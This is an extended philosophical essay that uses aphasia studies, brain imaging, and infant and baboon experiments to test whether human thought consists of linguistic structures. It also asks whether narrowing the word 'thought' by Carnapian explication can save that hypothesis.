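In *Rethinking scope islands*, Barker (2021) argues that relative clauses do not confine scope. He traces the belief that they do to a 1976 paper by Robert Rodman, who based it on just two sentences. In one of them, "Guinevere has a bone that is in every corner of the house", Guinevere seems to have a single enormous bone. Barker collects many ordinary sentences that behave differently. A reader of the instruction "Give the name that corresponds to each abbreviation" knows to give a different name for each one. Most of his examples use "each", which takes wide scope more easily than "every", so they do not settle how Dupre's sentence works. Philipp's experiments are more useful because they used "every".

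Barker suggests that verbs of thinking and communicating confine the scope of "every" to the clause they introduce, while other verbs may not. "Someone thought everyone left" is about one thinker, but "A student made sure that every invited speaker had a ride" could involve a different student for each speaker. This would explain why Dupre hears only one reading of the sentence about Frege, in which "told" introduces the clause. It therefore solves the overgeneration problem for scope.

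Audible movement shows nearly the opposite pattern. A question word can move out of the clause after "claim", a verb of communication, as in "What did Rahim claim that he read?", but it cannot move out of a relative clause, as in "*Which language did the department employ a teacher who speaks?" This is good evidence that scope and audible movement obey different restrictions. If they do, the ban on the second question is no reason to think that the grammar forbids the many-teachers reading.

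Philipp and Zimmermann consider an explanation that would keep a single set of restrictions. Some linguists think the noun a relative clause describes starts out inside the clause. If listeners interpret "a teacher" there, "every language" can move above it without leaving the clause. But Philipp also tested sentences such as "the monk had a dream that every fellow would leave", in which "a dream" cannot have started out inside the clause that follows it. Participants still accepted the reading in which there are several dreams 30 per cent of the time. That is less often than with relative clauses but well above the error rate, so this explanation cannot cover every case.

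The grammar produces the many-teachers reading if scope ignores islands or if the noun starts inside the clause, so on either account the sentence is not a counterexample to the identity hypothesis. If the grammar instead forbids the reading and listeners work it out by general reasoning, they should also be able to work out the missing reading of the sentence about Frege, which is just as easy to imagine.

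Giving up a single set of restrictions creates a problem for the identity hypothesis, because the Mandarin restriction on "why" supports a shared syntax only if relative clauses trap words that move inaudibly. According to Barker, the linguist James Huang argued in 1982 that inaudible movement escapes the rule about boundaries but obeys a different restriction. On a view like this, a relative clause could trap "why" but not "who", "what" or "every language", which would fit both the Mandarin evidence and the many-teachers reading.

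## Reasoning in people, infants and animals without working language

Someone who could still reason but could no longer build sentences would be a more direct counterexample to the identity hypothesis than any unusual sentence. Strokes and infections leave a few people in roughly this condition. If people think in linguistic structures, then losing language should stop them reasoning, and reasoning should activate the brain areas that process language. In a 2024 review of evidence from these patients and from brain imaging, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson conclude that both predictions are false. A defender of the identity hypothesis can answer that the patients have lost only externalization, the ability to convert between inner structures and spoken or written sentences, and that the brain's language areas carry out this conversion.

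### Causes and false beliefs

S.A., a retired police officer, lost most of his language after an infection on the left side of his brain. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal published tests of him in 2000, which Adams (2020) describes in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*. S.A. could not put a proposition into speech or writing, match sentences to pictures or judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Varley and Siegal found no sign that he had any grammar left. He differs in this from most people with agrammatism, the loss of grammar after brain damage, who can still manage simple sentences and who, a sceptic could say, think with whatever grammar they have left.

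The researchers showed him a picture of, for example, a car that had crashed into a tree, and he pointed to the most likely cause from a choice of an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. In a standard test of arranging drawings into a story, he scored at the 84th percentile. They also showed him a pillbox with buttons in it and asked what somebody else would think it contained. The right answer is pills, because the other person has not looked inside. To make the question clear without sentences, they had him guess how many balls were in a bag while looking at a card marked "think", then count them while looking at a card marked "really". His answers about other people's beliefs were well above chance, though not perfect.

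S.A.'s prediction that a stranger will expect pills is a thought in the narrow sense, since it draws on knowledge of boxes, medicine and people. A defender of the identity hypothesis therefore cannot exclude it from the hypothesis, as she can an ant's sense of direction.

English usually expresses a thought about someone's belief by putting one clause inside another, as in "She thinks that the box contains pills". *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient, P.H., whose impairment extended to clauses of this kind. P.H. performed almost perfectly on tests of understanding what someone falsely believes, and on a non-verbal test of understanding what one person believes about another's belief.

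### Arithmetic and number patterns

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested S.A. and two other men with severe agrammatism, P.R. and S.O. (a former university professor with advanced training in mathematics). The study used arithmetic because, like grammar, it depends on structure. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" use the same words in different roles, just as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 use the same numbers in different roles.

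Each man listened to 100 sentences like the ones about the lion and chose between two pictures that showed opposite roles. Guessing would give a score of about 50. S.A. scored 49, P.R. 38 and S.O. 32. Yet on 40 subtractions, half with negative answers, S.A. scored 40, P.R. 37 and S.O. 35. They also solved most of 64 problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). Ignoring the brackets would give 24 instead of 6, but the three men made only seven such mistakes between them. When the researchers asked for ever larger numbers below a limit, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, and kept going.

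The men did not seem to be calculating in number words. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right numerals less than half the time, and S.O. could rarely write the word for a quantity in front of him. Spelke and Tsivkin's experiments suggest that bilingual students store exact sums in the language in which they learned them, but these men could calculate exactly without relying on number words.

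Their arithmetic was imperfect, and S.O. got only 11 of 20 ordinary divisions right. The comparison with language also has a weakness, because brackets in written arithmetic show which numbers belong together, whereas someone who hears a sentence has to work out how the words are grouped. The men may have been able to use a structure they could see but unable to recover one from a string of words.

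S.A. was 78 when he took part in a further study, Kean, Fung and colleagues' *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (2026). He and another man with severe aphasia, G.S., looked at pairs of number lists and tried to find the rule that turned one list into the other, such as reversing the list, adding two to every number or removing repeats. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. In a test where they completed patterns of shapes, both men scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

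Two patients is a small sample, but people with such severe aphasia are rare, and people with milder aphasia might be reasoning with the language they still have. A more serious worry is that S.A. took part in the studies of 2000, 2005 and 2026, so if the researchers have misjudged how much language he retains, the mistake affects all three.

### Patients who reason badly

Many people with aphasia reason less well than S.A. does. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, report difficulties with both reasoning and problem-solving. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, note that earlier studies consistently found the worst numerical problems in people with global aphasia, who have lost most of their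 ability both to produce and to understand language.

Kean and colleagues reply that the brain areas that process language lie close to others that people use for reasoning, so one stroke can easily damage both. This is a good reply, because two abilities that usually fail together may share a system or may only depend on neighbouring areas. If one survives without the other, though, they cannot depend on exactly the same tissue. The patients who reason well are therefore still evidence that reasoning and language are separate, even though other patients reason badly.

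### Whether the damage spares the language faculty

Varley and colleagues give two possible explanations of their results. Adults may have separate systems for the structure of sentences and of arithmetic, or one system for both, which brain damage has disconnected from language but not from numerals. A defender of the identity hypothesis would say something close to the second explanation. On her view, S.A.'s language faculty still builds structures that he reasons with, but he cannot turn them into sentences or recover them from the sentences he hears.

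Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why people with aphasia still understand some sentences. In 1976 Alfonso Caramazza and Edgar Zurif asked people with aphasia to match sentences to pictures. Those with Broca's aphasia, who speak haltingly and leave out many grammatical words, generally understood "The apple that the boy is eating is red". They had much more trouble when either person could have done the action, as in "The girl that the boy is chasing is tall". They evidently knew the words and knew that boys eat apples, but they could not use the grammar to tell who was chasing whom.

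A defender can explain this by saying that the words reach the language faculty but the clues to their arrangement do not. The faculty then combines "boy", "eat" and "apple" in the only sensible way. "Boy", "chase" and "girl" can form two equally sensible structures, and the faculty often produces the wrong one. This fits the hypothesis that word order is part of externalization, since damage to externalization could well destroy that information first. Someone who believes in Mentalese can give the same explanation, with a Mentalese sentence in place of the linguistic structure. Caramazza and Zurif's results therefore show only that the reply can account for these patients' errors.

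Other research makes it plausible that people can have trouble with grammar although their language faculty is intact. *Language Deficits, Localization, and Grammar* (Dick, Bates and colleagues, 2001) reports that grammatical difficulties like those in aphasia also occur in people without brain damage. *Grammatical parallelism in aphasia revisited* (2021), a study of 53 people who had had strokes, found that agrammatic speech did not reliably go with poor comprehension of grammar. If agrammatic speech always came from damage to a central store of grammar, comprehension should suffer too. But S.A. has trouble both producing and understanding grammar, in speech and in writing, so in his case the damage must affect something that all four abilities share. That could be the language faculty or a common system of externalization.

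Patients who cannot understand a sentence can sometimes tell whether it is grammatical. Wilson and Saygın's *Grammaticality Judgment in Aphasia* reports that earlier studies found people with aphasia typically do better at such judgements than at comprehension, which encouraged the view that they retain much of their grammatical knowledge. S.O. fits this pattern. He judged 35 of 40 written sentences correctly, when guessing would give about 20, but scored only 43 out of 100 at matching written sentences to pictures.

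S.O.'s score is poor evidence for the defender's reply, even though his language faculty appears to be working. The study doesn't reveal how he made his judgements. If he merely noticed small faults, such as a wrong ending, his score does not show that he can build whole structures. Suppose instead that he judged "The man killed the lion" by building its whole structure. According to the identity hypothesis, that structure is the thought that the man killed the lion, so he should have known which picture to choose. He had probably not forgotten the beginning of the sentence by the end, because Varley and colleagues tested his short-term memory and found it long enough for such sentences. If he built the structure and did not understand it, the structure is not the thought.

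S.A. and P.R. raise the opposite problem, since both were close to chance at judging grammar. A defender of the identity hypothesis can say that the sentences never properly reached their language faculties, so the test could not show whether those faculties work. That may be true, but she cannot then count every success as evidence of a healthy language faculty while blaming every failure on the route to it. The 2025 study *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* argues that people use linguistic processes even in tests that psychologists call non-verbal, including arranging pictures into a story. S.A. scored high on that test, but his score shows that his language faculty is intact only if nobody can do the test without linguistic structures, which is the point in dispute.

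### Deduction in a brain scanner

Brain imaging avoids some of these problems because researchers can use it to study healthy people. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby nerve cells. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, scanned 15 people while they judged whether one sentence followed from another. Some inferences depended on words such as "if" and "or", like the step from "If both X and Z then not Y" to "If Y then either not X or not Z". Others depended on who did what, like the step from "It was X that Y saw Z take" to "Z was seen by Y taking X".

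The participants also judged whether the same kinds of sentence were grammatical, and the researchers subtracted the brain activity during these judgments from the activity during inference. Inferences about who did what produced extra activity in areas long associated with language. Inferences with "if" and "or" instead produced extra activity in parts of the frontal lobes that earlier studies of deduction had identified. Coetzee and others later found consistent results using magnetic brain stimulation, in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (2023).

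A defender of the identity hypothesis can point out that one of the two kinds of inference did use the language areas. Monti and colleagues regard it as a linguistic transformation, like turning an active sentence into a passive one, but the participants still had to decide whether the conclusion followed. The subtraction also limits what the other result shows. People normally build a sentence's structure to judge whether it is grammatical. If they reason with the same structure, subtracting the grammar task from the reasoning task removes the activity that the hypothesis predicts and leaves activity from comparing and transforming structures.

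Monti and colleagues also raise the possibility that the language of thought is what linguists call logical form, the level of sentence structure that fixes meaning, and that it might extend across the brain well beyond the usual language areas. In that case, the frontal areas would be operating on linguistic structures. Their experiment therefore counts against the hypothesis only if the usual language areas do most language processing, as is standardly assumed.

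### The language network

The position of the language areas differs from person to person, so if researchers average many brains, one person's language area may overlap with an area that does something else in another person. Kean and colleagues therefore located the language network separately in each of 29 adults. Participants read sentences and lists of made-up words in the scanner, and the researchers picked out the areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that responded more to the sentences. They then measured how those areas responded in other tasks, and used separate data to check the areas' response to sentences.

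The network responds to both speech and writing, and people use it to produce and understand sentences. Its activity also depends on grammatical structure, so it does more than process sounds or letters.

Seventeen of the participants looked for rules in lists of numbers, as S.A. and G.S. did, and then applied rules that the researchers had revealed. Seventeen looked for the odd one out among patterns, some of which required reasoning and some only a glance. Twenty-three judged three-sentence arguments. An easy argument had the premises "If the block is large, it isn't yellow" and "The block is large", and the conclusion "It isn't yellow". A hard one had the same first premise, followed by "The block is yellow" and the conclusion "It isn't large". Half the arguments used nonsense words in place of the ordinary ones. The table gives the difference in the language network's response within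 each task, in percentage points of signal change.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sentences minus made-up words | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule minus applying it | 0.26 |
| Hard arguments minus easy ones | −0.04 |
| Hard patterns minus easy ones | 0.15 |

Only the differences for sentences and for finding rules were statistically significant, and the difference for finding rules was about a sixth as large. Reasoning produced strong activity elsewhere. Finding rules and solving patterns activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Hard arguments activated other frontal and parietal areas, which Kean and others examine further in the preprint *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*.

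The arguments are weaker evidence against the identity hypothesis than they seem. The language network responded strongly to both easy and hard arguments, as it must when people read sentences. If thoughts are linguistic structures, participants had the relevant thoughts in both conditions. People may solve the hard arguments by thinking of extra steps, such as supposing that the block is large and noticing the contradiction, so a defender of the hypothesis must explain why these arguments produced no more activity in the network than the easy ones. But nobody knows how many extra structures those steps would require, or whether the scanner could detect them.

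The patterns are better evidence because they contain no sentences. The language network showed no significant response to the easy patterns, and its response to the hard ones was not significantly greater. People worked out rules and eliminated wrong answers with little activity in the network. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a non-verbal test of pure deduction, and that the scanner might not detect brief activity in the network. People could also solve the patterns by imagining shapes, so it is unclear how many propositional thoughts the task involves.

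Kean and colleagues suggest that reasoning has its own system because natural language is too vague and ambiguous for formal inference. Those flaws are a good reason not to reason in strings of English words, but Dupre's answer to Fodor about ambiguous sentences also applies here.

Their results also come from adults who learned to speak long ago. Kean and colleagues accept that language may help people acquire concepts, so Rothschild could still be right that learning a language makes new kinds of reasoning possible. But if language only helps build a system of thought that then works without it, the identity hypothesis is still false.

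### Whether the network only externalizes

A defender can accept all these results and say that the language network converts inner structures into strings of words and back again. Such a system would need to respond to grammar to turn {dogs, {chase, cats}} into the right English sentence. Because everything people read or hear in a scanner has already been externalized, comparing their responses to sentences and to made-up words cannot show whether the network builds structures or recovers them from strings.

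But if the network only externalizes thought, the language faculty proper must be somewhere else, and it should be active both when people understand sentences and when they reason without them. Research has not revealed an obvious candidate. In Kean and colleagues' study, finding rules and judging arguments activated different areas, and they cite evidence that people use still other systems to reason about physical events and other minds. This would be unexpected if a single faculty produced every thought, although such a faculty might be constantly active and so not show up when researchers subtract brain activity during one task from activity during another.

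Monti and colleagues suggest that logical form might be spread across the brain, in which case a defender of the hypothesis doesn't have to locate it in one place. As it stands, this suggestion also makes the hypothesis very hard to test. If any brain area active during reasoning may contain linguistic structures, no scan can show that people are reasoning without them. A defender needs to say how activity that carries a linguistic structure would differ from activity that carries another kind of representation.

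Dupre's ambiguous sentence about the keys in the basket suggests a way to do this. Its words are the same in both meanings, so a difference in brain activity between the two would not come from the words. Researchers could look for patterns of activity that distinguish the two structures in several such sentences, then show people silent films of someone moving objects and ask them to work out where the objects ended up. If the patterns appeared only in the language network, and only when people dealt with sentences, that would be evidence that people do not reason with those grammatical structures. If the patterns also appeared during the films, the hypothesis would gain some support, though a follower of Fodor could say that they belonged to Mentalese. The researchers would have to check that the patterns reflected grammar and not just the location of the keys.

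Patients could provide a similar test if researchers could examine their language faculties without using sentences. Suppose a patient learned to describe events with a new set of symbols and, without being taught to, followed restrictions that come from grammar rather than meaning. That would suggest that his language faculty had survived. If another patient followed no such restrictions in any medium but could still reason about causes and beliefs, the most natural conclusion would be that he was reasoning without that faculty. A defender of the identity hypothesis could reply that the damage had also cut off the faculty from the new symbols, but this reply becomes less plausible with each further disconnection she has to assume.

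### Infants and the hidden toy

To test whether infants can reason before they speak, researchers have looked for simple inferences that infants can show without words. One is reasoning by elimination. If a toy is in box A or box B, and it is not in box A, it must be in box B. This inference seems to require "or" and "not", so it interests people who think the mind contains symbols for them.

In a 2018 experiment, Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants aged 12 and 19 months animations of two objects whose top halves looked alike. A cup scooped up one of them from behind a screen, leaving only the object's top visible. The infants then saw the object that had stayed behind, so they could work out which one was in the cup. They looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong object, as infants tend to do when surprised. Their pupils had also widened earlier, when they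 could first have worked out the answer, which suggests that they were not just reacting to an odd final scene.

An infant might do this without "or" or "not". She could assume from the start that the cup holds one particular object and correct herself when that object appears elsewhere. Her visual system may help with the correction, since it already tracks objects that go out of sight. This would explain both the surprise and the wider pupils.

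Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used a stricter test in 2016. They hid one sticker in one of two cups and another sticker in one of a second pair, then showed the child that one cup in the first pair was empty. The other cup in that pair is the best choice because it certainly has a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance of having one. A child who only avoids the empty cup will choose among the other three at random. Children of three and older tended to choose the certain cup, but children of two and a half did not.

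Kean and colleagues mention failures at about this age and give two possible explanations. Children may need a certain amount of language before they can make the inference, or they may find it hard to keep so many cups in mind. The identity hypothesis doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Most children of two and a half can already put words together, so their language faculties are building structures. But a child who can build a structure for "or" may still fail to draw the right conclusion from it.

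Success at 12 months would not refute the hypothesis either. Dupre's version treats syntax as innate, so an infant may have an I-language long before she can pronounce a sentence. This reply is reasonable, since children clearly understand some words before they say them. But it has a problem similar to the one in Hinzen and Wiltschko's treatment of pointing. If any sign of reasoning in a silent infant counts as evidence of an I-language, studies of infants cannot test whether thought requires one. A defender would need separate evidence of grammar at that age, such as sensitivity to how phrases fit together, and would have to accept that reasoning might come first.

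Adults can also reason by elimination from wordless scenes. *Seeing inferences* reports that brain activity during this reasoning closely resembled brain activity during verbal reasoning. It suggests that people represent the logical form of a situation in the same way whether they see it or read about it, and that reasoning in natural language does not explain the similarity. The results fit that interpretation, but a defender of the identity hypothesis could equally say that the shared representation is a linguistic structure without sound, and the overlap is not evidence for one over the other.

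### Apes, baboons and empty cups

Even if infants already have an I-language, other animals do not according to Chomsky and his colleagues, who hold that only humans have Merge. In 2004 Josep Call reported that great apes could find food hidden in one of two cups after learning that the other was empty. An ape could succeed by avoiding empty cups, without inferring that the food must be in the other one. It might not even have considered both possibilities before it saw the empty cup.

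Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon tried to rule this out in 2021 by giving baboons a version of the test with two pairs of cups. The baboons favoured the cup that was certain to contain food, which they would not have done if they had only been avoiding the empty one. But they may not have used anything like "or". A baboon could treat each cup as having some chance of containing food and, when one turned out to be empty, add that cup's chance to the other cup in the pair. It would then favour the certain cup with only a rough sense of how likely each cup was to contain food. To show that animals reason with logical symbols, researchers would need a task in which these graded expectations lead to a different choice than logical reasoning does.

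The identity hypothesis concerns only human thought, but if baboons do make the inference, that would still be a problem for it, whether or not their reasoning counts as thought. If baboons can work out where food is without Merge, our common ancestors probably could too, and it would be surprising if people had lost that ability when they acquired language. *Generative Grammar: A Meaning First Approach*, which comes from Chomsky's own field, develops a similar view. It proposes that humans share complex mental representations with other species, independently of language, and that what sets us apart is our ability to communicate them. On this view, a person looking for her keys might eliminate the kitchen in much the same way as a baboon eliminates a cup, and use her language faculty only to tell someone where they are.

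## Whether narrowing the word "thought" rescues the hypothesis

A defender of the identity hypothesis can accept that people sometimes look for their keys in much the way a baboon looks for food, but deny that they are thinking when they do. Dupre describes a defence of this kind for sentences that people understand although the grammar cannot build them, and it would apply equally well to reasoning. The defender grants that people occasionally understand a sentence or solve a problem without building a linguistic structure, but says that they do so with a different kind of mental representation from the one they normally use. She keeps the word "thought" for the normal kind. If that kind consists of linguistic structures, then all thoughts are linguistic structures, and the other representations are not exceptions because they are not thoughts.

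Dupre models this defence on what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, a method for redrawing the boundaries of a concept. Scientists sometimes have good reasons to do this, although it may look like cheating, because anyone could defend the claim that all swans are white by refusing to call the black ones swans.

### Tomatoes, whales and Pluto

Explication means replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one that keeps most of its central cases. In everyday English, fruit is mostly sweet and people eat it for dessert, so a tomato is a vegetable. Botanists use "fruit" for the part of a plant that contains the seeds, so for them a tomato is a fruit. They replaced a concept useful for planning meals with one useful for studying how plants reproduce. They did not discover anything about tomatoes that cooks had missed. The new concept still covers apples, oranges and grapes,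 so it made sense to keep the old word.

Which concept to use depends on the purpose. In 1886, importers named Nix brought tomatoes from the West Indies to New York, where the customs collector charged them the 10 per cent duty on vegetables. Fruit was duty-free, so they sued. In its 1893 judgment, which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court agreed that tomatoes are botanically fruit. But the tariff dealt with tomatoes as food, and people serve them with the main course, so the court used the everyday meaning and ruled against the importers.

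*D. Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, lists his criteria for an explication. The new concept should be more exact than the old one, similar to it, as simple as possible, and fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state laws or to connect one theory with another. Carnap allowed the two concepts to differ considerably in what they cover. His example was the whale, which people counted as a fish until biologists found it more useful to exclude it.

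The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example. Astronomers had no binding definition of a planet, and they kept finding objects that resembled the nine they already recognised. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status because it had not cleared its neighbourhood, while the other eight kept theirs.

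Biologists had good reasons to stop counting whales as fish. Whales differ from fish in how they breathe, keep warm and feed their young, and their ancestry explains all of these differences. A defender of the identity hypothesis needs similar reasons for not counting some mental states as thoughts. If those states differ from thoughts only in lacking linguistic structure, she has made her hypothesis true by definition.

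### If "thought" covers several kinds of state

Suppose psychologists discover that the states people ordinarily call thoughts are of several kinds, with little in common. They might stop using the word "thought" in their theories. As Dupre points out, this would not help the identity hypothesis, because linguistic structures would then have nothing to be identical with. Psychologists might instead keep the word for one of the kinds, as the narrowing defence proposes, or accept that there are several kinds of thought.

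Carnap divided a concept in this way when he studied confirmation. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis likely, but also when it only makes the hypothesis more likely than before. Suppose a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. If *H* is the diagnosis and *E* is the test result, then *P*(*H* | *E*) is greater than *P*(*H*), so the test confirms the diagnosis in the second sense, but not the first, because the patient still probably doesn't have the disease. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several seemingly obvious principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap answered that some of the principles are about one kind of confirmation and some about the other, and he kept both concepts because scientists need them.

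If a defender of the identity hypothesis divided "thought" in the same way, she would have to give up her universal claim and say only that one important kind of human thought consists of linguistic structures. This is still a substantial claim, which Fodor would have denied, but a single counterexample would no longer refute it. It also fits current psychology better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many cognitive scientists hold that the mind uses representations in several formats, and Fodor himself suggested that mental images exist alongside Mentalese. Anyone who instead narrows the word has to explain why only one of these formats should count as thought.

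### The central cases

Dupre proposes that narrowing the word "thought" makes sense if linguistic structures form a natural kind and include most of the central cases of what people ordinarily call thought. A natural kind is a category whose members share an underlying nature that explains why they behave alike, as samples of gold do. A defender of the hypothesis may set aside exceptions that are "quirky and unusual", but if the exceptions are common and typical examples of thought, she is merely stipulating that her hypothesis is true. Dupre's own typical examples of thought are reasoning about what is true and about what to do.

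When two neighbours discuss whether the shop will open on Monday, they are clearly thinking, and everyone agrees that their language faculties are building structures. A defender of the hypothesis will count this as a central case in her favour, but Fodor would say that the neighbours translate those structures into Mentalese. The test gives no reason to prefer her account to his. We can use the test to decide how to treat exceptions once we have some other reason to believe that linguistic structures carry ordinary thoughts.

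Someone who hears "They is happy" probably repairs the sentence, in which case it is no exception to the hypothesis. Even if she understood it without any linguistic structure, few people would choose this as a typical example of thinking, so Dupre's defence works well here. But people make many mistakes when they talk, and if listeners understood all of those sentences without linguistic structure, this kind of thinking would no longer be unusual.

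Planning a route is harder to dismiss. A man driving to a hospital finds the road closed, pictures the streets and decides to cross the river further north. Most people would call this thinking, and it is common. A defender can reply that his picture of the streets comes from the mental systems he uses to find his way, which the identity hypothesis never covered, and that his thoughts in the narrow sense, such as his decision to cross further north and his belief that he will be late, are linguistic structures. The example is an exception only if he can reach the decision without linguistic structures, and his use of a mental map does not show that he can.

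Few people have severe aphasia, but the arithmetic they can still do may show how other people calculate too. S.O., the former professor who could calculate although he had lost most of his grammar, may have used a system that healthy people use whenever they do sums. Brain imaging gives this some support, since healthy adults who were looking for rules in lists of numbers used mainly areas outside the language network.

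A defender might answer that arithmetic is a specialised skill, more like vision than like thought. She cannot say the same of S.A.'s prediction that a stranger would expect to find pills in a pillbox, because working out what other people believe is as central a case of thought as any. If S.A. did this without linguistic structures, and healthy people do it in the same way, then the exceptions include central cases and Dupre's test counts against narrowing. To avoid this conclusion, she must argue that S.A.'s language faculty still worked and that he had lost only externalization. She would need that argument even without narrowing the word, so narrowing it does not help her with S.A.'s case.

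Dupre adds that a close similarity between human and animal cognition would also be a problem. If a baboon and a person both infer that the food must be in the other cup, and do so in the same way, their inferences belong to the same natural kind. A concept of thought that covered only linguistic structures would then split that kind in two.

### Believing the forbidden reading

Non-linguistic interpretation is grasping what an utterance means without building a grammatical structure for it. Someone who narrows "thought" to rescue the hypothesis has to say that such interpretation is not thinking. Dupre's three marks of thought (having a complete propositional content, belonging to the whole person, and entering into reasoning on any subject) give a strong reason to reject this claim, though he does not check the claim against them himself.

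Suppose a prospective student reads in a brochure, "This is the department which employs a teacher who speaks every language." Suppose also that his grammar cannot build the reading on which, for every language, the department has some teacher who speaks it. Experiments on similar sentences make that doubtful, but the defence is meant for cases where it is true. The student nevertheless grasps this meaning without a linguistic structure for it, and he believes it. He also knows that there are thousands of languages and that nobody could learn more than a small fraction of them, so he concludes that the department must have a great many teachers. He could not sensibly have reached this conclusion from the reading on which one teacher speaks every language, because he would have dismissed that as absurd.

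His belief has a complete content, which is true if the department has a speaker of every language and false otherwise. It belongs to him as a whole person, since he trusts the brochure and may apply for a place because of it. It combines with what he knows about languages and human memory, and could as easily combine with thoughts about salaries or the size of the building. It therefore has all three marks. A defender who says that it is not a thought has added a condition, that a thought must have a linguistic vehicle. But then no discovery about the student or anyone else could show that some thoughts are not linguistic.

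She may reply that the marks were never a strict definition. Dupre introduces them to help pick out what psychologists should investigate, and he is content to call states thoughts if they have these properties "more or less". People used to recognise fish by their fins and by their living in water. Whales have both marks, but biologists excluded them once they understood what most fish had in common. Perhaps the student's belief, similarly, has the marks of thought but is not a thought.

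This comparison is fair, but it works only if the difference explains other differences, and the student's belief seems to behave like his other beliefs. He would give it up if he learned that the brochure was a joke. If he also believes that a large department will have a good library, he will expect a good library. Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness therefore counts against excluding the student's belief. Psychologists want general laws about how people draw conclusions from what they believe, and those laws would be harder to state if "belief" and "thought" left out some of the states they apply to. A defender would have a better case if experiments showed that beliefs of this kind faded sooner than others, or that people could not use them to form longer thoughts.

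Her better reply is to deny that the student reasons with the non-linguistic state at all. Dupre assumes that inference depends on how the parts of representations fit together. According to the identity hypothesis, the student's belief that nobody could learn thousands of languages is a linguistic structure. If what he grasped from the brochure is in some other format, it shares no parts with that structure, so he cannot reason with the two together. He must first convert it into a linguistic structure, such as the one for "For every language, the department employs a teacher who speaks it". Until he does, his understanding lacks the third mark of thought, so she can exclude it from thought without changing the definition.

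This reply gives a principled reason for the boundary. It also predicts that someone who could no longer build linguistic structures might still understand a situation in some way, but could not combine that understanding with knowledge of other subjects. S.A. appears to have combined the two, which counts against the prediction unless his language faculty had survived. If people always convert what they grasp before reasoning with it, then every thought in Dupre's original sense is linguistic, and there is no need to narrow the word. The reply also raises the question of what the student's understanding consists of before he converts it.

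### Maps and images

The obvious candidates are mental images and mental maps. Some philosophers have proposed that beliefs in general are relations to inner maps. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that a map's content depends entirely on its parts and how they are combined. The parts need not look like what they stand for. A cross can stand for a church, and if someone moves the cross to the other side of the river, the map represents the church as being there. Camp holds that content depends on parts and their combination even in maps that have no fixed stock of basic symbols. The line for a river, for instance, can take any number of shapes, whereas a language has a limited list of words.

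A mental map, like a belief, can also be accurate or inaccurate, and people act on it. It would therefore be unwise to deny that a state is a thought just because it is map-like. But maps and images are poorly suited to expressing logical operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps.

A map might show a church north of a river and a school south of it. Someone who thinks the map is wrong may not have another map in mind, because they may not know whether the church, the school, or both are in the wrong place. Mapmakers can show that something is absent by crossing out its symbol or by treating every blank space as a place where nothing is there. But crossing out a symbol denies one feature at one place, and it cannot show that at least one of two features is wrong without showing which. If every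 blank means that nothing is there, the mapmaker has no way to show that they did not know what was there.

"Or" is difficult for similar reasons. Shading a map can show that the keys are somewhere in the kitchen, meaning in one part of it or another, but it can't show that either the keys are in the car or Tom has lost them. A person could keep two maps in mind and remember that one of them is right, but neither map would represent the "or", so she would have to represent it in some other way.

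Quantifiers such as "every" and "some" raise a further problem. A map of three churches, each with a car park beside it, fits the thought that every church in the town has a car park. But the map also shows how many churches there are and where they stand, which the thought leaves open. The student would have the same trouble picturing the many-teachers reading. He would have to imagine particular teachers and decide which spoke Welsh and which spoke Tamil, although the brochure does not say. Even if he pictured thousands of languages, nothing in the image would show that he had included them all.

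For this reason, Dupre doubts that narrowing "thought" will help with the sentence about the department. Its second reading depends on the order of "every" and "a", and non-linguistic formats seem worst at expressing that kind of content. The defence is more plausible when the content is simple and spatial, for example when someone works out from a few broken words and a gesture that the suitcase goes under the bed.

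A defender could suppose that the student uses a non-linguistic format that has symbols for "every", "or" and "not" and combines them as a sentence does. But that format would be Mentalese, and it would rival the identity hypothesis even if she didn't call it thought. She would have accepted that people have a second system that can express logically complex thoughts, so she could no longer argue that one system is simpler than two. She would also need to explain why people use this system only for odd sentences if it can do everything that reasoning requires. She could instead suppose that the format resembles a map, but then it probably could not represent the content of the hardest cases.

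### When the disagreement is only about a word

If a defender of narrowing and her opponent agree about what happens in the student's head, they may seem to disagree only about what to call it. Viktoria Knoll discusses a standard example of such a dispute, in which two people appear to disagree because they use "billion" for different numbers. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, the right response would be to declare it over.

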